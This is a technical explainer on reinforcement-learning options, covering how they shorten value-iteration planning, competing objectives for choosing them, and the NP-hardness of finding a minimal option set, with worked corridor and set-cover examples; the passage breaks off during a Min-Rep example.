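# Finding a small set of useful sub-behaviours in reinforcement learning: why it is computationally hard, and what follows for learning hierarchies automatically

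## Sub-behaviours and how they shorten planning

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, takes an action, and its environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Each action is usually tiny, such as setting the force on one joint of a robot or moving a figure one square on a grid, so useful tasks take hundreds of steps. People plan in larger steps. Someone crossing a building thinks "go to the door, then down the stairs". Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to give artificial planners similar ready-made courses of action, which last several steps and which the agent can call as a unit. The field that studies them in reinforcement learning is called hierarchical reinforcement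 learning. Their names in the literature include skills, macro-actions and options, and "sub-behaviour" is an informal word for them all.

A few well-chosen sub-behaviours can shorten planning a great deal, but choosing them is provably hard. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the smallest set that brings planning time under a given limit is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Understanding the proof requires the standard model of a task and a way to count planning time.

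### States, values and passes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the average reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step and $0.9^{11}$, about 0.31, on the twelfth.

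A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for every state it gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

The best achievable values, written $V^*$, satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

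$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward for its best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. An agent that knows $V^*$ and the model of the task can act optimally by looking one step ahead.

Unfortunately $V^*$ stands on both sides, so the equation does not hand over the answer directly. Value iteration gets there by repetition. It starts from some guess $V_0$, often zero everywhere, and feeds each guess through the right-hand side to get the next:

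$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big]$$

A pass is one update of all the states, and this literature usually measures planning time in passes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets out the textbook version, in which the program stops once no state's value has changed by more than a small threshold, so it typically needs one further pass to check that it has finished. Jinnai and colleagues instead count the passes needed for every value to come within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of $V^*$ and stay there. The counts below use their definition.

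Value iteration is slow because each pass spreads information about a reward back by only one action. If the only reward is 12 steps from the agent, the value of the agent's state doesn't reflect it until the 12th pass. An action that spanned several steps would spread the information further in each pass.

### An option is a long action

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) formalises a sub-behaviour as an option, which has three components: a start set $I$ of states in which the agent may choose the option, a policy $\pi$ that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta$ that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends on arrival there. One of the paper's examples is a routine that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. The start set might be the states in which the charger is in sight, the policy steers towards it, and the routine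 stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, after which the robot chooses again. A primitive action, meaning a single-step action of the environment, is an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can freely mix primitive actions with longer options.

To plan with an option, value iteration needs to know only what the option earns on the way and where it ends. Both quantities need care with the discount, because an option may last a varying number of steps $k$. The reward model adds up the discounted rewards from start to stop, where $r_i$ is the reward on the option's $i$-th step:

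$$R_\gamma(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_i \;\Big|\; s, o\Big]$$

The transition model weights each possible ending by how late it comes:

$$T_\gamma(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\,\Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid s)$$

Take an option that always stops in the same doorway, half the time after three steps and half the time after five. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its entry for the doorway is $0.5 \times 0.729 + 0.5 \times 0.590$, or about 0.66. The missing third is the price of the delay. With the discount already inside the model, the update becomes

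$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_{o}\Big[R_\gamma(s,o) + \sum_{s'} T_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\,V_i(s')\Big]$$

where the maximum runs over the primitive actions and over every option that may start in $s$. The states that the option passes through on the way drop out of the calculation altogether. Sutton and colleagues showed that the values still converge. As long as the primitive actions stay on the list they converge to the same $V^*$ as before, so added options can change how fast the planner finishes but not what it finds. If the primitive actions go, the planner finds the best that the options alone allow, which may be worse.

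Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways, which has become the field's standard test-bed. Each move takes the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They wrote eight options by hand, two per room, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits. With the goal in a hallway and only single moves to plan with, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per pass. When the planner used the hallway options instead, the first pass gave accurate values for the rooms next to the goal and the second extended them to the remaining rooms, so the planner had a complete optimal policy after two passes.

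Sutton and colleagues note that this case was favourable because the goal was a place where options stop. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone can never solve the task, so they gave the planner single moves as well as options. For the first two passes, values spread from the goal one cell at a time, through single moves alone. Once they reached a hallway, the options spread them from room to room, and by the fourth pass the values were close to correct everywhere.

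### A corridor, worked in full

We can count exactly in a simpler task, a corridor with the goal at one end and twelve other states in a row, at distances 1 to 12 from the goal. The agent can step towards the goal or away from it, and steps never fail. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, so the true value of the state at distance $d$ is $0.9^{\,d-1}$. Value iteration starts with every state's value at zero.

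On the first pass, only the state at distance 1 gets its correct value, because it is the only state from which one action can lead to the reward. The state at distance 2 gets its correct value, 0.9, on the second pass, and the state at distance 3 gets its correct value, 0.81, on the third. The farthest state doesn't get its correct value until pass 12.

A point option is an option that starts in exactly one state and ends in exactly one state. Suppose we add one that runs from distance 7 to the goal. Its discounted reward is $0.9^6$, about 0.53. This equals the true value of its starting state, so distance 7 has the correct value after the first pass. Correct values then spread from both the goal and distance 7. Distances 1 to 6 become correct on passes 1 to 6, and distances 8 to 12 on passes 2 to 6, so planning takes six passes. No other starting point does as well. With an option from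 distance 6, distance 12 is not correct until pass 7, and with one from distance 8, distance 7 is not correct until pass 7.

The option does temporarily give some states values based on a detour. On pass 2, the state at distance 6 gets a value of 0.48, based on stepping back to distance 7 and taking the option from there. On pass 6, the true value of 0.59 arrives from the goal side and replaces the 0.48, because the update takes the maximum.

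With two options, the best starting points are distances 5 and 9. They divide the corridor into three stretches of four states: 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. In each stretch, the nearest state has its correct value after one pass and the farthest after four. The table shows the pass on which each state first has its correct value.

| Options start at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Passes needed |
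|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5, 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 7, 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With $k$ options, correct values spread from $k+1$ places, counting the goal, and reach at most $\ell$ states from each place in $\ell$ passes. Twelve states therefore need $12/(k+1)$ passes, rounded up. A fourth option saves no passes, because 12/5 still rounds up to 3. A fifth reduces the number to two, and no further option helps until there are eleven, one for every state except the one nearest the goal.

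The speed-up depends on starting from values that are too low. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, with no discount and no extra reward at the goal, the true values run from −1 to −12, so a starting value of zero is too high. On the first pass, the option from distance 7 gives the correct value of −7, but a single step gives −1, and the update keeps the larger, wrong value. The value at distance 7 becomes correct only on pass 7, and the value at the far end only on pass 12, just as they would without the option. Starting from −100 everywhere restores the speed-up. Sutton and colleagues mention a finding by Hauskrecht and colleagues that extra options can even slow value iteration down when the starting values are optimistic.

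### What options cost

Each option gives the planner one more thing to evaluate in every state where the option may start. In the corridor, this hardly matters. Without options, two possible steps in each of twelve states make 24 evaluations per pass, or 288 over twelve passes. Adding one point option makes it 25 evaluations per pass but only six passes, for a total of 150, and three options reduce the total to 81. An option that can start anywhere adds twelve evaluations to every pass, so a large collection of such options can cancel the savings from fewer passes. Researchers studying fixed action sequences encountered this early and called it the utility problem. Options can also reduce the work per pass if they replace the single moves. In the four-rooms example, a typical cell has only two hallway options, compared with four single moves, and each option has fewer possible outcomes to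 average over. Planning with the hallway options alone therefore took less computation per pass, as well as fewer passes.

The number of passes leaves out a larger amount of work, which is computing an option's policy and its two models before planning starts. Jinnai and colleagues state that they assume the models are given and ignore the computation needed to produce them. In the corridor, the model of the option from distance 7 already contains the true value of distance 7. Eleven options would let planning finish in one pass, but building them would already require solving the task.

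So far the agent has known the task's transition probabilities and rewards. An agent that has to learn them must first reach the reward by chance, and a badly chosen option does far more damage to this search than to planning. An agent that starts at the far end of the corridor and chooses at random between its two steps reaches the goal after 156 moves on average, if a step away from the goal at the far end leaves it in place. With the point option from distance 7 to the goal added, and picked as often as either step when the agent is there, the average falls to about 47 decisions. If that option is replaced with one that can start in any state and runs back to the far end, the average rises to 225,072 decisions. In planning, the same bad option would be a minor inconvenience at most, because taking the maximum discards it. Planning would still take 12 passes, with 36 evaluations each instead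 of 24.

The corridor exaggerates a real effect. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the usual ways of adding options to learning agents and found that options influence learning through how the agent explores. They also warned that options may make learning worse. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this theoretically, but only in deterministic environments where reward is rare. They found that sub-behaviours help less when solutions are less compressible, meaning that they share fewer patterns that a short list of sub-behaviours could capture. They also constructed environments in which macro-actions, here fixed sequences of primitive actions, make exploration harder no matter which ones the agent gets or how many. Roughly, these are environments where almost any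 sequence of actions solves the task from some starting state, so solutions look random and have no pattern to exploit.

Abel notes that it is often prudent to remove the primitive actions when adding options, because keeping both gives a learning agent more branches to search at every step. However, the best policy may then no longer be available. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent using a door-opening skill on a stuck door. An agent that still controls its own joints could push and jiggle the door, which an agent with only the skill cannot do.

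### What "hard to find" means

One line of arithmetic is enough to find the best options for the corridor, but most tasks are less regular. In a task with 1,000 states, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten starting states, and a computer that tested a billion of these sets every second would need more than eight million years to test them all. Whether a faster method exists is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input.

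Complexity theory counts a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling the input then multiplies the work by four for $n^2$ or eight for $n^3$, which is manageable. If the work grows like $2^n$, adding a single item doubles it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Planning in an MDP with a known model can also be done in polynomial time.

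NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. One example is whether there are three point options with which value iteration finishes this task in ten passes. Finding the three options may be laborious, but checking them only requires running value iteration and counting the passes. Every problem in P is also in NP. It is not known whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that it does not.

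A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. Suppose a host wants to invite as many of fifty acquaintances as possible without including any two who are not on speaking terms. A second host wants to remove the fewest people from the same list so that no such pair remains. The people left on the second host's list are a largest group the first host could invite, so a fast method for either problem is also a fast method for the other. To show that a new problem is hard, a proof translates every case of a problem widely believed to be hard into the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. The direction of the translation is easy to get wrong. Translating the new problem into a hard one does not show that the new problem is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

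A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP. NP-hardness describes only the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on all inputs, but some inputs, such as the corridor, can still be easy.

When the smallest set is too hard to find, we can look for an algorithm that guarantees a set close to it in size. An algorithm has approximation factor 2 if its set is never more than twice as large as necessary, so it returns at most six options where three would do. The factor may grow with the size of the task. If it equals the natural logarithm of the number of states, it is about 7 for 1,000 states, and the algorithm could return twenty options where three would do, which might still be useful. A factor equal to the number of states is useless, because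 it would permit 3,000 options in a task with only 1,000 states in which to start one.

### Who picks the options

In the four-rooms example, Sutton and colleagues chose the options themselves from the doorways on the map, wrote the eight policies, and supplied accurate models of all eight. Much of the theoretical case for hierarchy also assumes that good options are available. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work* points out that the proven benefits rely on access to near-optimal options, which practitioners typically do not have. Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent may need more experience and computation to discover the structure of a task than to solve it with a flat agent, one that uses primitive actions only. Discovery is then worthwhile only if the agent can reuse what it found, over many tasks or a long life. Few tasks have structure as easy to see as doorways on a map, and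 for the others a person or an algorithm still has to decide which options the agent gets.

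## Stating what counts as the best small set

Choosing the best set of options requires a way to compare sets. Most methods start from an intuition, such as that options should lead to doorways or to places the agent has rarely visited. Jinnai and colleagues object that these methods don't optimise any precise measure of performance, so their options can only be compared by experiment. Hershkowitz, Jinnai and colleagues (2019), in *Skill Discovery with Well-Defined Objectives*, add that it is often unclear under what conditions such a method works. Both papers begin by defining the quantity to improve. This means deciding which options are eligible, which quantity to cap and which to minimise, which planner to assume and how many tasks to cover. Each of these decisions can change which set is best.

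### Fewest options or fewest passes

Write $L(O)$ for the number of passes that value iteration needs when the planner has the primitive actions plus the options in $O$, and write $O_p$ for the collection of all point options. More options generally mean fewer passes, so one of the two has to be capped before we can minimise the other. The smallest-set problem, which Jinnai and colleagues abbreviate to MOMI, caps the passes at $\ell$:

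$$\min_{O \subseteq O_p} |O| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(O) \le \ell$$

The fewest-passes problem, or MIMO, caps the number of options at $k$:

$$\min_{O \subseteq O_p} L(O) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |O| \le k$$

In the twelve-state corridor, if planning is capped at four passes, the smallest set has two options. A cap of five also requires two, because the best single option only reduces planning to six passes. With up to four options, the fewest possible passes is three, and three options are enough to achieve it.

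Both problems share a yes-or-no version: can at most $k$ point options bring planning to within $\ell$ passes? For the corridor with two options, the answer is yes for four passes and no for three. A fast method for either problem would answer this question, and we could then solve the other problem by raising $k$ one step at a time until the answer became yes. So for exact answers it hardly matters which problem we choose.

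The choice between minimising the number of options and minimising the number of planning passes matters more for approximate answers. Suppose we want the corridor solved in three passes, which takes three options. A smallest-set algorithm with approximation factor 2 may return six options, but planning will finish in three passes, so it suits someone with a hard deadline for planning. A fewest-passes algorithm with the same factor keeps to three options, but planning may take six passes, so it suits someone with room for only a few options.

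The error $\epsilon$ and the starting values $V_0$ are also inputs to both problems. An option that halves the number of passes from one $V_0$ can save none from another, as in the corridor with a cost of 1 per step, so a set can be called the smallest possible only for the stated $V_0$.

### Why the problem needs point options

The definitions above allow only point options. Without that restriction, the single-task problem has a trivial answer, which is one option that may start in any state, follows the optimal policy and stops at the goal. Its reward model for a state is the discounted reward of acting optimally from there, which is $V^*(s)$ by definition. In the corridor its twelve entries are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.31, and the first pass copies them into the value table. This one option is therefore enough for any cap on passes. But it doesn't help solve the task, because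 writing it down requires having already solved it.

A less obvious difficulty is that one option can contain almost any amount of behaviour. An option has a single policy, but a policy lists what to do in each state, so two runs that never visit the same state use separate parts of the list. Jinnai and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-state task and one option that can start in state 1 or state 6 and can end in state 2 or state 9, where the runs from the two starting states are unrelated. A household robot could have one option that fills the kettle when called in the kitchen and opens the car door when called in the garage. In the corridor, a single option that starts at distances 4, 7 and 10 and walks to the goal reduces planning to three passes, just as three point options do. If we count such an option as one, the size of a set is a very poor measure of how much behaviour we have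 given the planner.

Point options deal with both difficulties. Each has one starting state and one stopping state, so it contains a single stretch of behaviour and cannot hold the whole optimal policy. Splitting that policy up takes one option for each starting state, which raises the count. Jinnai and colleagues also note that when actions never fail, finding a point option's policy is just finding a path, and each point option adds a fixed amount of work to a pass. They add that any option that always stops in the same state can be rewritten as a collection of point options.

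Rewriting options as point options can greatly increase their number. In a four-room grid with 104 cells, where nearly every cell offers two hallway options, the eight hallway options count as about 200 point options, although a programmer would store them as eight short routines. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) rejects the restriction to point options because more general options could make planning much faster. Point options also cannot cover an action that might send the agent permanently to either of two places, because the option could not be sure of reaching its one stopping state.

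### What the pass count takes for granted

The smallest-set problem assumes that we know the MDP. This is true for a puzzle, a board game, a warehouse with an accurate map, or anything else with a reliable simulator, but not for a robot in a building it has never seen. Jinnai and colleagues also note that options which help planning may not help learning, and vice versa. When the environment is unknown, Hershkowitz and colleagues use a different measure, the expected cover time, which is the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every state. If every step counts equally and the only task is to reach a goal, the average number of steps the walk needs is at most the expected cover time, wherever the goal is. They present this as a worst case because they assume, reasonably, that a sensible explorer does better than a random walk.

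This criterion also doesn't count the work of building option models. That is reasonable for an agent that already has options and their models, such as a robot with tested controllers for grasping and docking, or for one that will reuse the same models across many tasks. It is hard to defend for a single new task. Even measuring $L(O)$ requires $V^*$, and an agent that has $V^*$ doesn't need to plan. On a single task, the smallest-set problem is therefore mainly useful for evaluating practical methods. A researcher can solve a small task completely, work out the fewest options that would have been enough, and see how close a practical method came to that minimum.

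This definition assumes value iteration as the planner, and $L(O)$ counts the passes until every state's value is right. This measure suits a task with few enough states to list, in which the agent might start anywhere. If the agent always starts four steps from the corridor's goal, its starting state has the right value after four passes without any options, and the twelve passes needed for the far end don't matter. The measure fits large games even less well. Programs for them often use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures from the current position and never visits most states, so there are no passes to count. *OptionZero* (2025) describes a method that discovers options and uses them inside such a search. The smallest-set problem doesn't cover this method, and Abel says that a model built on value iteration captures only part of how options speed up planning.

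Counting passes also ignores how long each pass takes. This matters little with point options, or on a machine with enough processors to update all the states and options at once, where the running time depends mostly on the number of passes. The count can be badly misleading on a single processor with options that can start anywhere.

### Counting operations instead

Wan and Sutton count elementary operations. In each pass, the planner considers every option available in every state, and for each one every state in which it might end. If planning takes $b$ passes, the total for a set of tasks $N$ is

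$$b \times |N| \times |S| \times \sum_{s} |\Omega(s)|$$

where $\Omega(s)$ is the menu in state $s$, meaning all the options and primitive actions that the agent may choose there.

Computing this total while searching for options would be slow, because every change to an option requires a new model and a new run of value iteration. The total also doesn't show in which direction to change the options. Wan and Sutton therefore use a substitute that an agent can estimate from experience, the number of decisions it makes on its way to the goal. If nothing is random and the starting values are low, the number of passes needed to find a policy equals the number of decisions the policy makes to reach the goal. In the corridor with options from distances 5 and 9, an agent at the far end makes four decisions (three single steps and then one option), and planning takes four passes. With randomness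 the two numbers can differ slightly, as in Wan and Sutton's example, where value iteration needs three passes to find a policy that runs 2.5 options on average.

Their objective, to be maximised, is

$$J = \sum_{n} \sum_{s} d_0(s)\,\Big[\bar{v}^{\,n}(s) + c\,\tilde{v}^{\,n}(s)\Big]$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks and $d_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first term, $\bar{v}^{\,n}(s)$, is the expected reward. The second, $\tilde{v}^{\,n}(s)$, is minus the expected number of choices the agent considers before the task ends, where each decision adds the size of its menu. The constant $c$ sets the penalty for considering one choice.

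The corridor shows how the second term behaves. An agent with only single steps, starting at a random distance, makes 6.5 decisions on average with two choices each, so it considers 13 choices. Adding the point option from distance 7 reduces this to 7.5. Adding an option that can start anywhere and walks all the way to the goal reduces it to 3, because the agent makes one decision with three choices. No other set that adds to the single steps can do better, as long as every added option is available in every state. The best addition is therefore again the trivial one, an option that solves the whole task. Wan and Sutton accept this and conclude that the objective needs to cover several tasks, preferably more tasks than options, so that there are too few options to give each task its own. The best options are then the parts that solutions to different tasks share.

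An example with two rooms joined by a hallway illustrates this. The agent starts in the left room, and the four tasks have their goals in different places in the right room. The best single option takes the agent through the hallway and one cell beyond it. If the option stopped in the hallway, every task would need an extra decision to take the same step to the right. If it went further, it would take the agent the wrong way for some of the goals.

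Wan and Sutton then tested the objective in a four-room grid with 20 training tasks and 16 test tasks, each with its own goal cell. Every step gave a reward of −1, and $c$ was 0.2. Their algorithm learned two options, one leading clockwise through the rooms and the other anticlockwise, and both stopped at room entrances. On the test tasks, the best learned options needed as few operations as two hand-designed hallway options. Runs that scored higher on the training tasks usually needed fewer operations on the test tasks. The learned options scored slightly higher than the hand-designed ones because they sometimes detoured through the corners of a room, where most of the training goals were.

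In that first version, every option was available in every state, so each added option gave the planner one more choice in every state. The best score was −13.33 with two learned options, −13.23 with four and −13.39 with eight. A second version also learned the probability that each option would be available in each state. Its best scores rose from −13.15 with two options to −12.62 with four and −12.21 with eight. An option's start set, which much of the later literature fixes to include every state, is therefore useful in planning because it saves the planner from considering options where they are pointless.

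I would read the match with the hand-made options cautiously, partly because the operation count excludes learning. It leaves out the 100 million training steps that each run took on a grid of about a hundred cells, and the further million that the agent took to learn the option models. Jinnai and colleagues likewise don't count the work of learning models. The test goals also lay in the same four rooms as the training goals.

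The smallest-set problem also requires the planner to reach the optimal values, whereas maximising $J$ can sacrifice some reward to reduce computation. In the experiment with two learned options, each decision had six choices and so carried a penalty of 1.2, while each step carried a penalty of 1, so an option that wasted a step but saved a decision would have raised the score.

### Candidate lists and many tasks

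Another way to avoid the trivial answer is to keep general options but choose them from a fixed list of candidates $O'$:

$$\min_{O \subseteq O'} |O| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(O) \le \ell$$

Hershkowitz and colleagues state the smallest-set problem in this form, and the version with point options is the special case in which the list contains all of them. The list might hold the controllers a robot already has, or everything three discovery methods proposed. This form is probably the closest to the problem an engineer faces. But the quality of the answer depends on the list. If a complete solution is on the list, it is chosen, and if nothing on the list is good enough, no subset meets the cap.

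The last version replaces the single task with a probability distribution $D$ over tasks and caps the average number of passes:

$$\min_{O \subseteq O'} |O| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{M \sim D}\big[L_M(O)\big] \le \ell$$

Suppose the corridor's goal is equally likely to be at either end. Two point options that both lead to the left end give four passes when the goal is there and twelve when it is at the right end, an average of eight. One option towards each end gives six passes in both cases, which is better on average, although neither task has its best pair. If the list also includes the general options "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end", choosing those two reduces every task to one pass. As with $J$, the problem becomes trivial once there are as many options as tasks.

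An average can hide a bad case, since a set that solves nine tasks in one pass each and a tenth in 51 still averages six. Averaging also requires a distribution over tasks. Jinnai and colleagues take this as given. Wan and Sutton also start from a fixed set of tasks, but they list this as a limitation because they think an agent should discover for itself which tasks are worth practising. In *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time*, Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris (2025) avoid specifying tasks in such detail. They look for options that shorten the distances between any two states, which suits a planner whose next goal could be any state.

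### Which objective suits which purpose

Someone choosing a set should first identify which resource is scarce, and someone judging a published set should check that the objective used to choose it matches the intended use.

| Purpose | Suitable objective |
|---|---|
| Planning must finish by a deadline | Smallest set for a given number of passes |
| There is room for only a few options | Fewest passes for a given number of options |
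| Judging a method's options on a small, fully solved task | Either of these, comparing the method's set with the best one |
| Choosing from controllers that already exist | Smallest subset of a candidate list |
| Planning for a known mix of tasks | Smallest set for a given average number of passes |
| The goal changes and could be any state | Short distances between all pairs of states, as in Ivanov and colleagues |
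| One processor, and options that can start in many states | Few choices on the way to the goal, as in Wan and Sutton |
| Exploring an unknown environment with a rare reward | Low expected cover time |

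## Why the smallest set is NP-hard to find, and hard to approximate

Capping the passes or capping the options leads to the same question, whether at most $k$ point options can bring planning to within $\ell$ passes. Jinnai and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard, so the smallest-set and fewest-passes problems are NP-hard too. Their proof is a reduction from set cover, a classic NP-hard problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether $k$ subsets from a given collection together contain every element of a list. For example, a company faces a set-cover problem when it wants to hire as few applicants as possible who together speak every language it needs. No known method is fast in every case as the lists of languages and applicants both grow.

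### Set cover as a planning task

The reduction turns a set-cover problem into a deterministic task. The task has one state for each element, one for each subset, a copy of each subset state, and a goal. From an element, the agent can move to any subset that contains it. Each subset leads only to its copy, which leads only to the goal. The number of passes is capped at two.

Suppose the elements are the numbers 1 to 6 and the subsets are X = {1, 2, 3}, Y = {4, 5, 6} and Z = {2, 3, 4, 5}. The task then has 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13 states. Element 2 has two actions, because it belongs to both X and Z, while element 1 can only move to X.

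As in the corridor, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true values are 1 for the copies, 0.9 for the subsets and 0.81 for the elements. Value iteration starts from zero and gets the copies right on pass 1, the subsets on pass 2 and the elements on pass 3. With a cap of two passes, only the elements are late, each by one pass. The copies exist only to cause this delay. If the subsets led straight to the goal, every element would be correct on pass 2 and no options would be needed.

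A point option from X to the goal gives X its correct value on pass 1, so elements 1, 2 and 3 get theirs on pass 2. It doesn't help elements 4, 5 and 6, which cannot reach X. In general, an option from a subset to the goal gives the elements of that subset, and no other elements, their correct values by pass 2. The table shows the pass on which each element first has its correct value.

| Options to the goal from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Passes needed |
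|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| X, Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| X, Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two options are enough, and the only pair that works comes from X and Y, the only two subsets that together cover all six numbers. The option from Z covers more elements than any other option, but it is not in the best pair. Adding any single option leaves the pass count at three, so comparing pass counts one option at a time does not help find the pair either.

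### Why a small option set is a small cover

The table contains only options that run from a subset to the goal, but a proof has to cover every point option. A one-step option duplicates a primitive action, so it saves nothing. Longer options can run from a subset to the goal, from an element to a copy, or from an element to the goal. An option that starts at an element helps only that element, because no other state leads there.

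We can therefore replace any option that starts at an element with one that runs to the goal from a subset containing that element. The element is still on time, and the subset's other elements now are too. If two replacements produce the same option, the set gets smaller. So if some set of at most $k$ options meets the cap, then so does some set of at most $k$ options that all start at subsets. Those subsets form a cover, because any element outside all of them would be late. Conversely, if $k$ subsets cover all the elements, the $k$ options that start at them meet the cap, so the two problems always have the same answer.

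The translation is quick to compute. A set-cover problem with 1,000 elements and 500 subsets becomes a task with 2,001 states. A fast method for choosing options would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and through set cover, every problem in NP.

In the task used in this proof, moves never fail and every route from an element to the goal takes exactly three steps, so every policy is optimal, even a random one. The hardness comes from the overlaps between the groups of states that different options help, not from chance, unknown rewards or the difficulty of the task.

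Two passes is the lowest cap at which finding the smallest set is hard. With a cap of one, every state more than one step from the goal needs its own option, so there is no choice to make. The same argument works for higher caps if we lengthen the path from each subset to the goal.

The construction also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the fewest-passes problem can always come within a factor of less than 3/2 of the best solution. In these tasks, the smallest possible number of passes with $k$ options is two or three, provided $k$ is smaller than the number of elements. An algorithm with that guarantee would have to return two whenever two was possible, and so would solve set cover.

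### The limit for deterministic tasks

Since the number of options equals the number of subsets, known limits on approximating set cover also apply to finding the smallest option set. If an algorithm always returned an option set at most five times the minimum size, the swaps would turn that set into a cover at most five times the minimum size. Jinnai and colleagues combine this with Raz and Safra's 1997 result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover guarantees a factor below $c \ln n$, where $c$ is some positive constant. The smallest-set problem is therefore hard to approximate within a factor of order $\log n$, even if the task is deterministic and every point option is available.

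The written proof contains a small mistake in that it equates the number of states with the number of elements. The example above has 13 states and six elements. The order of the bound still holds as long as the number of subsets is at most a fixed power of the number of elements, because the logarithms of the numbers of states and elements then differ by at most a constant factor. However, the constant in the bound changes. If the number of subsets is the square of the number of elements, the logarithm of the number of states is about twice that of the number of elements, and the constant is half as large.

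The bound describes how the approximation factor grows with the size of the task, so it does not give a factor for any particular task. It implies that no constant factor, such as 2 or 10, can hold for all deterministic tasks.

### Options that help only together

In a deterministic task, one option is enough to rescue a late state. Each option therefore has its own list of states that it rescues, regardless of which other options are in the set, which is why set cover fits so well. When moves are random, the states an option rescues can depend on the other options in the set.

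Jinnai and colleagues give an example with five states. From $s_0$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.5 each, and from either of them it goes through $s_3$ to the goal. Without options, planning takes three passes. With the corridor's rewards, the true value of $s_0$ is 0.81. An option from $s_1$ to the goal makes the value of $s_1$ correct on pass 1, but the value of $s_2$ is still zero, so on pass 2 the value of $s_0$ is only $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.405$. An option from $s_2$ alone has the same problem. With both options, $s_0$ reaches 0.81 on pass 2. Since neither option alone reduces the number of passes, a method that scores options one at a time would reject both.

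In this small example, a single option from $s_0$ to the goal would also work. Both random outcomes lead to the same goal, so the option is certain to end in one state. The hardness proof for stochastic tasks rules out such an option by sending the two outcomes to different goals.

The proof starts from Min-Rep, a problem Kortsarz introduced in 2001. It is like setting up file exchange between offices in two countries, where only some pairs of offices need a link. Each linked pair has a list of compatible program pairs, and the link works if each office has installed its program from at least one pair on the list. The aim is to make every link work with as few installations as possible. Min-Rep combines an "or", since any compatible pair will do, with an "and", since both programs in the pair must be installed.

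In these terms, the example that Jinnai and colleagues draw has London and Leeds on one side and Paris and Lyon on the other.

| Link | Compatible programs |
|---|---|
| London–Paris | $a_1$ with $b_2$ |
| London–Lyon | $a_2$ with $b_3$, or $a_3$ with $b_1$ |
| Leeds–Lyon | $a_3$ with $b_1$ |

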